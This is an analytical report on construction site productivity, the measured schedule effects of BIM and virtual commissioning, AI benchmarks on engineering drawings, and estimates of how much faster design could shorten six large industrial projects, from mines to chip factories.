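Observers measure *time on task* by walking round a site and noting what each worker is doing. Direct work physically adds to the building, such as pulling cable or welding pipe. *What a Waste of Time* (Wandahl, Neve and Lerche, 2021) collected 474 case studies from the 1970s onwards and found that direct work took up 43.6% of the time on average, with no significant differences between trades or between countries. The average is uncertain because the studies define direct work differently. The remaining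 time includes necessary tasks such as reading drawings, taking measurements and carrying materials.

In a 2006 Construction Industry Institute survey, 1,996 craft workers listed what kept them waiting. Their answers, as reported by ENR, included missing forklifts, tools they could not find, prefabricated parts that needed fixing, and engineers who had not answered questions about unclear plans. Electrical contractors and consultants described similar problems in EC&M's *How to Reduce Lost Labor Hours on Electrical Construction Projects* (2023), and said that more than half of an electrician's day is sometimes unproductive. In a study of mechanical, electrical and plumbing workers, Görsch et al. (2024) emphasise tasks that crews begin before everything they need is in place.

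Better drawings and quicker answers from engineers would reduce the first kind of waiting, and design checks might catch some of the parts that don't fit. Missing materials, forklifts and tools are problems of purchasing and site management. The Construction Industry Institute's method for overlapping design with construction would limit all these losses, because crews start only work that is ready. The institute also set up a research programme to find methods that would raise craft productivity by 50%, initially by increasing direct work, according to Michigan Building Trades. At the same working speed, a 50% gain would require direct work to rise from 43.6% to about 65% of the day.

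The average implies about 4.4 hours of direct work in a ten-hour day. If better planning turned just one hour of waiting into direct work, output would rise by 23% and the chip factory would take 17.5 months instead of 21.5. With the same gain but 20% fewer workers, it would take 21.9 months, so the recovered hour would make up for nearly all of the shortage. If 15 minutes of that hour had been spent waiting for drawings or engineers' answers, eliminating that wait alone would save a little over a month.

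## What digital design tools have done for schedules

Crews wait less when drawings are clear and parts fit, and for about 20 years software companies have sold digital models as a way to get both. The models help engineers find mistakes earlier, but the best-controlled comparison found no clear reduction in project time. Since 2025, researchers and companies have also been testing AI tools for design and planning. The tools read drawings well but are much worse at designing, and the tests have not measured how much sooner a plant would open.

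### From drawings to models

With *building information modelling* (BIM), engineers work from a shared 3D model instead of separate drawings. The model stores data about each object, such as a pump's position, shape, weight, supplier and maintenance schedule. If an engineer moves the pump, the software can update every drawing that includes it. Several other tools build on such a model.

- *Clash detection* software compares the models of different trades and lists the places where two objects occupy the same space, such as a duct that runs through a beam.
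- *Schedule simulation*, or 4D modelling, links each object to a task in the schedule. Planners can then watch the plant go up week by week and notice, for example, that two crews need the same room.
- A *digital twin* is a model that engineers keep matched to a real plant, usually with data from its sensors. Vendors also use the term for a detailed model of a plant that nobody has built yet.
- In *virtual commissioning*, engineers connect the control software to a simulation of the machines and look for faults before the machines exist. They can later train operators on the same simulation, according to the consultancy CIMdata.
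- In *generative design*, an engineer sets goals and limits, such as the two ends of a pipe and the spaces it must avoid, and software proposes many layouts and ranks them.

Contractors often report how many clashes they found, but this is a poor measure of time saved. Crews would have fixed many of them on the spot, and the rest would have delayed the opening only if they fell on the critical path.

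### Measured effects on duration

Papers on BIM often quote a 7% reduction in project duration, which would be about four months on a 60-month project. The best test of such claims is *A quantitative study of the relationship between project performance and BIM use* (Kelly and Ilozor, 2019), which used data on 93 completed commercial projects in the US. After controlling for other differences between the projects, it found no significant effect of BIM on performance at the usual 95% confidence level. Projects whose builders used BIM during construction overran their schedules by more than the others, but this difference was significant only at the looser 90% level.

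That last result is weak evidence that BIM slows projects down. At the 90% level, about one comparison in ten looks significant by chance, and contractors may use BIM on jobs that are harder in ways the researchers didn't control for. With only 93 projects, the researchers could also have missed a gain of a few percent. The projects are at least seven years old, and both software and crews have improved since.

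*Demystifying construction project time-effort distribution curves*, by Lu, Fung and colleagues, compared two public housing projects in Hong Kong, one with BIM and one without. The BIM project was 85% complete when they collected the data, so its later figures are projections.

| | With BIM | Without BIM |
|---|---|---|
| Design stage | 22 months | 31 months |
| Construction | about 45 months | 45 months |
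| Whole project | about 67 months | 76 months |
| Design payments per square metre of floor | HK$321 | HK$220 |

The design stage was nine months shorter with BIM, although the owner paid 46% more per square metre for it. Construction took equally long on both projects, even though the BIM building had 20% less floor area. On these figures, BIM shortened design but took more effort, and it did not speed up construction. However, the design stage included foundations and bidding, so ground conditions could explain part of the difference. Fung was a senior official of the housing authority that owned both projects.

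Reviews of many studies have not settled whether building information modelling (BIM) shortens schedules. According to *Building information modelling (BIM) and the return on investment*, 23 studies from 2000 to 2020 reported returns on BIM between −83.3% and 39,900%. This range probably reflects differences in how researchers counted the benefits more than differences in the software. Another review, *Effects of Building Information Modeling on Construction Projects Delay*, found BIM beneficial across several regions and types of project. But reviews depend on the quality of the studies they collect, and Kelly and Ilozor described their study as the only one that had controlled for project features unrelated to BIM.

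### Virtual commissioning

The largest claimed time savings are in commissioning, the last phase of a project. Siemens' *Simulation shortens real commissioning time up to 70%* describes software for machine tools. In another Siemens publication, a supplier reports using simulation to cut downtime at a customer's plant from nine weeks to three. Siemens sells the software and chose which supplier to quote, and "up to" describes the best case. Stopping a production line to install new equipment is also a much smaller job than starting up a power station.

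Semiconductor Digest reported that Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte recommended virtual commissioning as the best way for American chip factories to catch up with Taiwan's. He argued that engineers could "commission the fab without the fab being built", but gave no figure for the time saved.

Commissioning is usually on the critical path, so time saved there should bring the opening forward. Commissioning takes six months in the 54-month example. If a third of that went on testing control software, and simulation removed 70% of that testing, the plant would open about six weeks earlier. Simulation would not help much with physical faults. Many components failed their tests at Vogtle, and engineers could not have found a damaged valve or a missing cable in a model.

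### Crossrail

Crossrail, now called the Elizabeth line, is a 73-mile railway across London with 26 miles of new tunnels and ten new stations. Its managers set up their digital systems between 2008 and 2012, before the British government required BIM on public projects. The Department for Transport (2017) reported that the team was proud to be building a digital version of the railway alongside the physical one. PMI's *Everything in One Place* gave the team's estimate that waste and errors took about 2% of the budget, compared with 5 to 12% on typical British projects, and described the railway as on course to finish in 2018, on time and on budget.

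In July 2018 Malcolm Taylor, who worked on the information systems for Crossrail, the London railway project, published a paper on their benefits. The next month the company announced that it would miss its December 2018 opening date. The central section opened in May 2022, almost three and a half years late.

*Crossrail Project* (Taylor, 2018) reports several savings from using a digital model. In a trial at one station, recording progress on a tablet directly into the model cut the work from 96 hours a month to 26. Linking the model to the schedule and quantities saved two staff posts per contract on some sites. At Farringdon station, planners spent £120,000 testing construction sequences in the model and released £8 million from the budget for risks. These savings in staff time and money do not show that any station opened sooner.

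The National Audit Office's *Completing Crossrail* (2019) attributes the delay to how the project was run. Managers held to a fixed opening date and compressed the remaining work, so crews were finishing stations and installing railway systems at the same time. The company divided the job among 36 main contracts without making each contractor coordinate its work with the others. Changes to designs and contractors' schedules cost about £2.5 billion between 2013 and 2018. From 2015 managers worked from an "aspirational" plan that did not adequately reflect how tasks depended on each other. They did not start a realistic one until late 2018.

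A 3D model helps planners see whether a cable tray fits, but a 4D model only displays the schedule they load into it. If the schedule omits a dependency, the simulation omits it too. On London's Crossrail project, trains had to switch between three signalling systems, and the software for this was late. In early 2018 managers alternated train tests with construction to find problems early, but the software was unfinished, so the tests produced few useful results while taking time and space from the construction crews.

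Even after the first announcement, Crossrail's managers did not know how much work remained, although they had one of the most detailed digital models in the industry. The National Audit Office later reported another 10 to 20 months of delay, partly because of the pandemic and partly because the railway was further from completion than anyone had understood. There is no way to know whether Crossrail would have been even later without BIM, but it does show that a detailed digital model cannot make up for a bad schedule.

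Siemens, its customer and Crossrail reported time savings from tools they had sold or chosen themselves, and one of the owner's officials co-wrote the Hong Kong study. Kelly and Ilozor, who had no evident stake in BIM, found no time savings.

### Why saved design hours may not reach the finish date

Design teams often use the time saved by faster drafting to try more versions. A team with 12 weeks to settle a layout can try four versions if each takes three weeks, or 12 if software cuts that to one week. The plant may be cheaper or easier to run as a result, but it opens on the same date because the team still uses all 12 weeks.

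Reviews can also limit how much time faster design saves. Suppose engineers take four weeks to prepare a set of drawings, and the owner and other contractors take six to approve it. Halving the preparation time shortens the cycle from ten weeks to eight, a 20% cut. If the engineers then send out twice as many drawings at once, approvals may take longer than before.

Contracts can keep the 3D model from the companies that build the project. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) reports that designers start in 3D software but coordinate and hand over most of their work as 2D drawings. Most other companies on a project receive only the prints, so they cannot search or edit the designer's files. At Crossrail, several sites used 4D modelling, although the contracts never specified it. Taylor recommends making an up-to-date 3D model a required deliverable. Similarly, an official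 review advised sponsors to write requirements for digital data into a project at the start, according to Construction Management. The Hong Kong housing authority similarly required the contractor to prepare five short videos from the model so that the team could rehearse the construction sequence.

### AI that reads, checks and draws

Two benchmarks from 2026 test AI on real engineering drawings. Mankodiya and colleagues inserted errors into documents from public building projects and tested in 196 tasks whether AI agents could find them. *CivilCADBench*, by Zheng, Wu and colleagues, uses bridge and tunnel drawings and compares the output of seven models with the designers' own files.

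| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Find mismatches between the index of a drawing set and its sheets | 98% |
| Answer questions about a printed drawing | over 93% |
| Redraw one printed page as an editable file | 91% |
| Find cross-references that lead nowhere | 84% |
| Put each redrawn object on the right layer, such as reinforcement or outline | 60% |
| Work out the values that change when a part changes size | 48% |
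| Check a supplier's proposed product against the drawings and specifications | 23% |

The 48% score is for the tasks closest to actual design. In one, a concrete slab widens from 325 to 350 centimetres, and the model has to recalculate the number and length of the steel bars and correct the tables that list them. If about half of such values are wrong, an engineer has to check them all, which could take as long as doing the calculations without the model.

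Performance also depends on whether an error shows up in the text. When Mankodiya and colleagues mislabelled parts of a drawing, the agents caught every error that was detectable from the text alone, but scored 5% when they had to follow a line from a label to the object it pointed at. The models in that test date from early 2026 and newer ones are probably better, but Zheng and colleagues' results from November still show a wide gap between reading and designing. Neither group timed the work against engineers, so the scores measure accuracy, not how much time a design office would save, and an engineer would still have to approve the output.

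Pipe routing, a narrow task, is further along. *A self-learning framework for adaptive free-form pipe routing in aeroengines* (2025) describes software that adapts a pipe's route to a design change in about 25 seconds. The researchers compared this with retraining the software from scratch, and they had not yet tackled crowded layouts with many pipes, which are the hard part of a power plant. *Design for Manufacturing* (2026) compares a newer method with other algorithms on eight pipes. Neither paper compares its method with an engineer's work.

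Structural engineers have used language models mainly to write analysis scripts, produce building models from written briefs and check models against building codes. *Training-Free Agentic Computer Vision for Structural Component Detection* (2026) describes a system that drafts a structural model from floor-framing drawings. Each change the AI proposes must pass automatic checks, and a separate call to a language model can reject it.

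Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026), in *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*, warn against relying on an AI agent to review designs made by an agent built on the same model. They argue that such a reviewer is not truly independent, so its findings are evidence for a human reviewer. They expect checking to limit how fast design work can go, because AI can propose designs faster than anyone can verify them. In their scheme, agents propose changes, conventional software does the calculations, and accountable engineers authorise the result.

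Schweidtmann and Demeyer propose storing a chemical plant's whole design as linked text files, as programmers do with software. Today, when an engineer replaces a pump, someone has to update the piping diagram, flow calculation, layout, instrument list and control logic by hand. With linked files, software could find every affected item and test it. Schweidtmann and Demeyer expect this to cut design rounds from weeks to hours, and they expect construction to become the bottleneck. They mention early industrial pilots with much faster rounds but give no figures, and Demeyer's company sells software of this kind.

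### Westinghouse and Google

Westinghouse is also applying AI to construction. In July 2025, it and Google Cloud announced a trial in which software generated work packages for the AP1000's modules (*Westinghouse to Accelerate U.S. Nuclear Reactor Construction*, 2025). A work package specifies what one crew should build and which parts and drawings to use. Building a reactor involves hundreds of thousands of tasks, and planners usually take months to write the work packages from the design documents.

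That November, Westinghouse demonstrated the scheduling software on a model of one room for air-handling equipment (*Can AI deliver nuclear on time and on budget?*, Nuclear News, 2025). The room needed 345 tasks, which the software estimated would take 160 days and cost $3.8 million, allowing for late deliveries and absent workers. Crews had 14 tasks scheduled for one day, but three could not go ahead. The software replaced them with the most useful tasks that were ready, and after ten rounds of optimisation its cost estimate fell to about $2.8 million.

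The software estimated both cost figures, so the 26% saving is the difference between two forecasts. The published accounts do not give a shorter duration for the room, but planning is faster. A new schedule takes seconds or minutes instead of a week, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *A Google Cloud-Westinghouse Partnership is Using AI to Keep Nuclear Projects* (2025). Supervisors approve each change before crews receive it, and Westinghouse says an engineer makes the final decision.

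Rescheduling could still matter more than faster drafting, because it could reduce the time crews spend waiting. A crew that learns a week late that a part is missing may lose days, whereas the software could give it other work the same morning. Whether the reactor opens sooner depends on the replacement work. If those tasks already had months to spare, keeping the electricians busy helps the budget, but the missing part delays the opening as much as before.

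## How much of the schedule faster design could remove

Doing the design work ten times faster would have saved between 0% and about 40% of the elapsed time in the six cases, and less than 20% in four of them. The savings would have been largest in the two reactor cases, where the designs were new. Cost is a poor guide to the time saved, because engineering usually takes a small part of the budget but can still delay the rest of the project.

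### Engineering's share of cost, hours and time

The Construction Industry Institute's *A Framework and Practices for Cost-Effective Engineering* (1998) concluded that engineering could cost as little as 2% of a project for standard plants made up mostly of bought equipment, where the usual share was 5 to 10%. It could not for custom process plants, where the usual share was 15 to 20%. For fossil-fuel power plants, NETL (2021), a US government energy laboratory, adds 15 to 20% to the cost of equipment, materials and labour to cover engineering, purchasing and site management, which makes those services 13 to 17% of the combined cost.

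The last three rows below are rough estimates. For a mine, the processing plant is assumed to be half the cost and to need as much engineering as a custom process plant, with engineering making up 5% of the remaining cost. For a chip factory, engineering is assumed to be 10 to 20% of the building's cost, and the building 20 to 30% of the total cost. The reactor figure is the cost of 5 million engineering hours at $150 an hour, as a share of Vogtle's original $14 billion budget.

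| Project | Engineering's share of cost |
|---|---|
| Standard plant, mostly bought equipment | 5–10% |
| Custom process plant | 15–20% |
| Fossil-fuel power plant, with purchasing and site management | 13–17% |
| Mine | 10–13% |
| Chip factory | 2–6% |
| First pair of reactors of a new design | about 5% |

Detailed engineering took about one hour of work for every $1,000 of project cost, in 2003 prices, across 992 projects, mostly refineries and chemical plants (Findley 2008, *Market Trends*, a presentation for Independent Project Analysis, or IPA). At that rate, a $500 million plant would need about 500,000 hours, or 125 engineers for two years.

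Office work takes a much larger share of the schedule. Sargent & Lundy's *Cost & Performance Estimates for New Utility-Scale Electric Power Generating Technologies* allows 24 months for the development, permitting and engineering of a coal plant and 36 for construction, so the first phase takes 40% of the schedule. Merrow, IPA's founder, says in ENR's *Project Failures Often Pre-Ordained by Shortchanging Scoping Phases* that building is only the last third of a project, which leaves two-thirds for the earlier work. Both figures include permits and waiting, so they are upper limits on design's share.

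A month saved in front-end engineering is more likely to bring the opening forward than a month saved in detailed engineering. Owners usually commit their money when 10 to 40% of the project is defined, so most of the drawing comes after that decision, while suppliers are making equipment and crews may be on site. Many of those drawings can be finished somewhat late without delaying the opening. Before the decision, there is less other work going on at the same time as the engineering, so delays in the engineering are more likely to delay the whole project.

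### Whether more front-end work shortens the total

According to *Setting up for success* (2020), by the British government's Infrastructure and Projects Authority, projects with thorough front-end work are typically 10 to 15% faster than average and cost 20% less. If the gain applies only to construction, a 30-month build would finish three to four and a half months sooner, and four extra months of studies would roughly cancel the time saved.

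Evidence from Independent Project Analysis (IPA) points the same way but is weaker on time than on cost. The March 2025 *IPA Newsletter* compares 12 low-carbon projects, such as biofuel and carbon-capture plants, with 436 others of similar complexity. The low-carbon owners, trying to meet subsidy deadlines, started with poorly defined projects and planned to build 14% faster than average. Their projects took 46% longer than planned and cost 31% more than estimated. In the newsletter's example, a plant that normally takes 30 months is planned for 26 as a low-carbon project but takes 38, seven or eight months longer than normal.

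That comparison probably exaggerates the penalty. The other projects also ran 25% late, so if their owners planned for 30 months, they took 37.5 months, about as long as the low-carbon plants. The rushed projects clearly cost more than their owners expected, but it is less clear that they opened later than they would have with more preparation.

The June issue of Independent Project Analysis' *IPA Newsletter* (2025) reports that, on smaller projects at existing plants, owners who prepared well spent 8 to 9% of total cost on defining the project. Those who prepared badly spent about three percentage points less on definition but got about 15% less for their money. Only 13% of projects began with a good definition. These are correlations, and a company that prepares carefully may also build carefully.

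Findley gives the most direct estimate of how faster engineering affects a schedule. Projects with 10% better engineering productivity finish 3% sooner. If that productivity gain meant design took 10% less time, design would be holding up the project for about 30% of its schedule. That is more than in most of the six cases, but Findley's projects were much smaller, with a median cost of $24 million, and good teams probably did the rest of the job faster too.

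The same newsletter that describes the low-carbon projects reports that engineering on industrial projects now takes about 50% longer than planned, while a routine project opens three to six months late. If engineering is planned to take a year, it finishes six months late, so between half and all of that delay carries through to the opening date, assuming nothing else delays the project. IPA's president, Nekkhil Mishra, blames a shortage of experienced people at owners and contractors. AI could ease that shortage even if it never designed a plant on its own.

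### The six cases

The months in the table come from the timelines of each case. A dash means the phase fell outside the period or ran alongside a longer one.

| Case | Total months | Studies and design | Approval | Other waiting | Building and start-up | Months held up by design (design share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution, discovery to planned opening | 476 | 220 | 148 | 36 | 72 | 24–84 (5–18%) |
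| SunZia, application to operation | 216 | – | 112 | 71 | 33 | 0–12 (0–6%) |
| NuScale, first approach to certification | 178 | 104 | 74 | – | – | 26–78 (15–44%) |
| Vogtle 3, first concrete to operation | 124 | – | – | – | 124 | 11–44 (9–35%) |
| Gas plant, if the developer orders in December 2026 | 75–78 | 3–6 | – | 60 | 12 | 3–6 (4–8%) |
| TSMC's first Phoenix factory, announcement to volume production | 54 | 11 | – | – | 43 | 3–11 (6–20%) |

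The design estimates rest on these assumptions.

- At Resolution, engineers need two years after the last drilling results for the work that construction depends on. The high estimate adds five of the 18 years before the company filed its mine plan. Drilling, shafts and money account for the rest.
- SunZia's high estimate counts half of the two years that its owners spent redrawing the route after New Mexico dismissed their application. The low estimate treats all of that time as negotiation.
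- NuScale was waiting for its own engineers for between a quarter and three-quarters of the time before it applied. It spent the rest on test equipment, experiments and raising money.
- Vogtle's low estimate applies the design's share of the extra cost to the time that the next American units should save. The high estimate blames design for the whole saving.
- The gas developer takes three to six months to choose the plant's size and turbine. A new customer is a better guide to the present wait than Homer City.
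- Design alone held up TSMC for between three and all 11 of the months before construction.

NuScale's total excludes building a plant, and Vogtle's excludes the years before first concrete. Design would probably take up a smaller share of a whole reactor project's schedule than either row suggests, because each row covers the part of the process where design mattered most.

### Two scenarios

In the first scenario, engineers design ten times faster and nothing else changes. Each month that design held up the project shrinks by 90%.

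In the second scenario, the people preparing documents for approval also work ten times faster. Each federal environmental review still needs 17 months for scoping, field surveys, comment and the final wait. Waiting for documents accounted for between half and all of the remaining time, which was 55 months for SunZia's two reviews and 41 for Resolution's first environmental statement. For NuScale, the remaining time is the 26 months that the regulator spent writing the certification rule, excluding the comment period. Faster document work saves no time in the other three cases, because their permits mostly arrived in time or overlapped with other work.

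The second scenario also halves the rework from design errors. In Forsyth and colleagues' model of an American reactor that took 98 months to build, such errors caused about three and a half of the 26 months of delay, or about 13%. Halving that would save just under 2% of building time. If the same share applied to Vogtle's 82-month delay, design errors would account for about 11 months, and halving the rework would save about five and a half. Vogtle's high estimate stays the same because it already counts every avoidable problem as a design problem.

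| Case | Saved by faster design | Longest remaining phase | Saved in the second scenario | Longest remaining phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 22–76 months (5–16%) | Drilling and shafts | 41–114 months (9–24%) | Drilling and shafts |
| SunZia | 0–11 (0–5%) | Federal approval | 25–61 (12–28%) | State permit and customers |
| NuScale | 23–70 (13–39%) | Tests and fundraising, or federal review | 35–94 (20–53%) | Tests and fundraising, or safety review |
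| Vogtle 3 | 10–40 (8–32%) | Suppliers, crews and testing | 15–40 (12–32%) | Suppliers, crews and testing |
| Gas plant | 3–5 (4–7%) | Turbine queue | 3–6 (4–7%) | Turbine queue |
| TSMC | 3–10 (5–18%) | Building and tool installation | 3–11 (6–20%) | Building and tool installation |

Faster paperwork saves the most time at SunZia, but the project might not have gained all of that time, because the owner also had to sign up buyers and complete a grid study.

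The second scenario may be too pessimistic for Resolution. Finishing the first environmental statement even 18 months sooner would have meant publishing it in mid-2019. The law required the land transfer within 60 days, so the company would already have owned the land by 2021, when the government withdrew the statement. That could have saved up to another 53 months, although opponents would have sued in 2019 instead.

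Current AI tools fall well short of a tenfold speed-up in design. *AI in EPC*, by the consultancy Roland Berger, puts the typical saving at 10 to 20% of engineering hours in the disciplines where companies use AI. If a 20% cut in hours shortened design by 20%, TSMC would have saved at most two months and Resolution at most 17 months.

Faster design could also increase rework. Schweidtmann and Demeyer warn that an error in a shared template could spread to many designs at once, and that engineers may come to trust AI output too readily. If design errors doubled at Vogtle instead of halving, they would add another 11 months, more than the 10 months that faster design saves in the low estimate.

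### Whether faster thinking speeds up physical work

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) of Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that AI could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace many workers. AI could advise each worker in real time through cameras and microphones, which they think could double output by bringing average workers close to the best. Better planning could then triple output by bringing ordinary firms up to the level of top ones. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gains gives 12, which they round to ten. They call the analysis rough and say that the speed of the increase would depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt.

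Construction data support only part of this. Workers on site spend about 44% of their time on direct work, so eliminating all waiting, carrying and reading would raise output 2.3-fold at most. To reach the sixfold gain that better workers and better firms together imply, crews would also have to work about 2.6 times faster during direct work. Adding workers would raise output less than proportionally, because electricians take years to train and crowded crews get in each other's way.

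The argument is stronger for factories that make equipment. If GE Vernova doubled its planned turbine output from January 2027, it would finish its present orders about 22 months sooner. That is several times as much time as faster design saves a gas developer. Better planning might achieve some of that increase in output, but the suppliers would also need more casting furnaces, forging presses and machine tools. Davidson and Hadshar accept that AI would improve a firm's physical equipment more slowly than its management.

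Faster thinking can also change what gets built. A developer who prepared designs for turbines from two manufacturers might get a turbine two years sooner, a saving of about a third. SunZia might have avoided its 19-month dispute with the military and its second federal review, which took another 29 months, if its first route had been the right one. The scenarios include neither gain because they leave every decision unchanged and speed up only the work of carrying it out.

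Schweidtmann and Demeyer expect that once engineers can design and check a chemical plant in weeks, effort will shift to making plants quicker to build, for example from factory-made modules. In the 60-month example, adding modules to the two-month design saved another ten months.

The research group Epoch AI is more sceptical. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the wait for the next increase, because the company has to move from renting chips to building data centres, power plants and finally chip factories. It allows two to three years for a very large power plant and four to five for a new advanced chip factory. AI might optimise designs and robots might speed up construction, but Epoch AI considers these effects speculative and probably too small to prevent a slowdown.

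TSMC's 54 months fit that estimate for chip factories. Even the most favourable result in the second scenario leaves 43 months. Epoch AI was too optimistic about gas plants, because a developer who orders now faces more than six years. But it also cites the AI company xAI, which built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Similar projects usually take one to two years, so some normal lead times reflect how much owners are willing to spend and risk.

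Others put labour first. Fortune (2026) describes Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, as believing that the energy crisis is really a labour crisis. Farley told the magazine that even if companies build the data centres, it is unclear how the energy sector will support them, and that he expects large shortages. Independent Project Analysis' *New IPA Research Identifies Root Causes of Schedule Slip* finds that bad weather, such as summer heat in the Middle East, can also cut productivity on site by more than 20%. Managers often respond by bringing in more workers, which makes the site more crowded.

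Some physical steps, such as a round of test wafers, take a minimum amount of time, though better analysis can reduce how many of these steps a project needs. Engineers usually specify concrete by its strength after 28 days, but builders can use a mix that hardens faster.

Much of the disagreement is about robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology and abundant AI, the number of robots could double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. If robots can weld pipe and pull cable on a crowded site by the early 2030s, the building phases in the table could shrink much more than in the scenarios. Resolution's owners expect to start building in about 2029 and might benefit, but robots would not have shortened their 12-year wait for federal approval.
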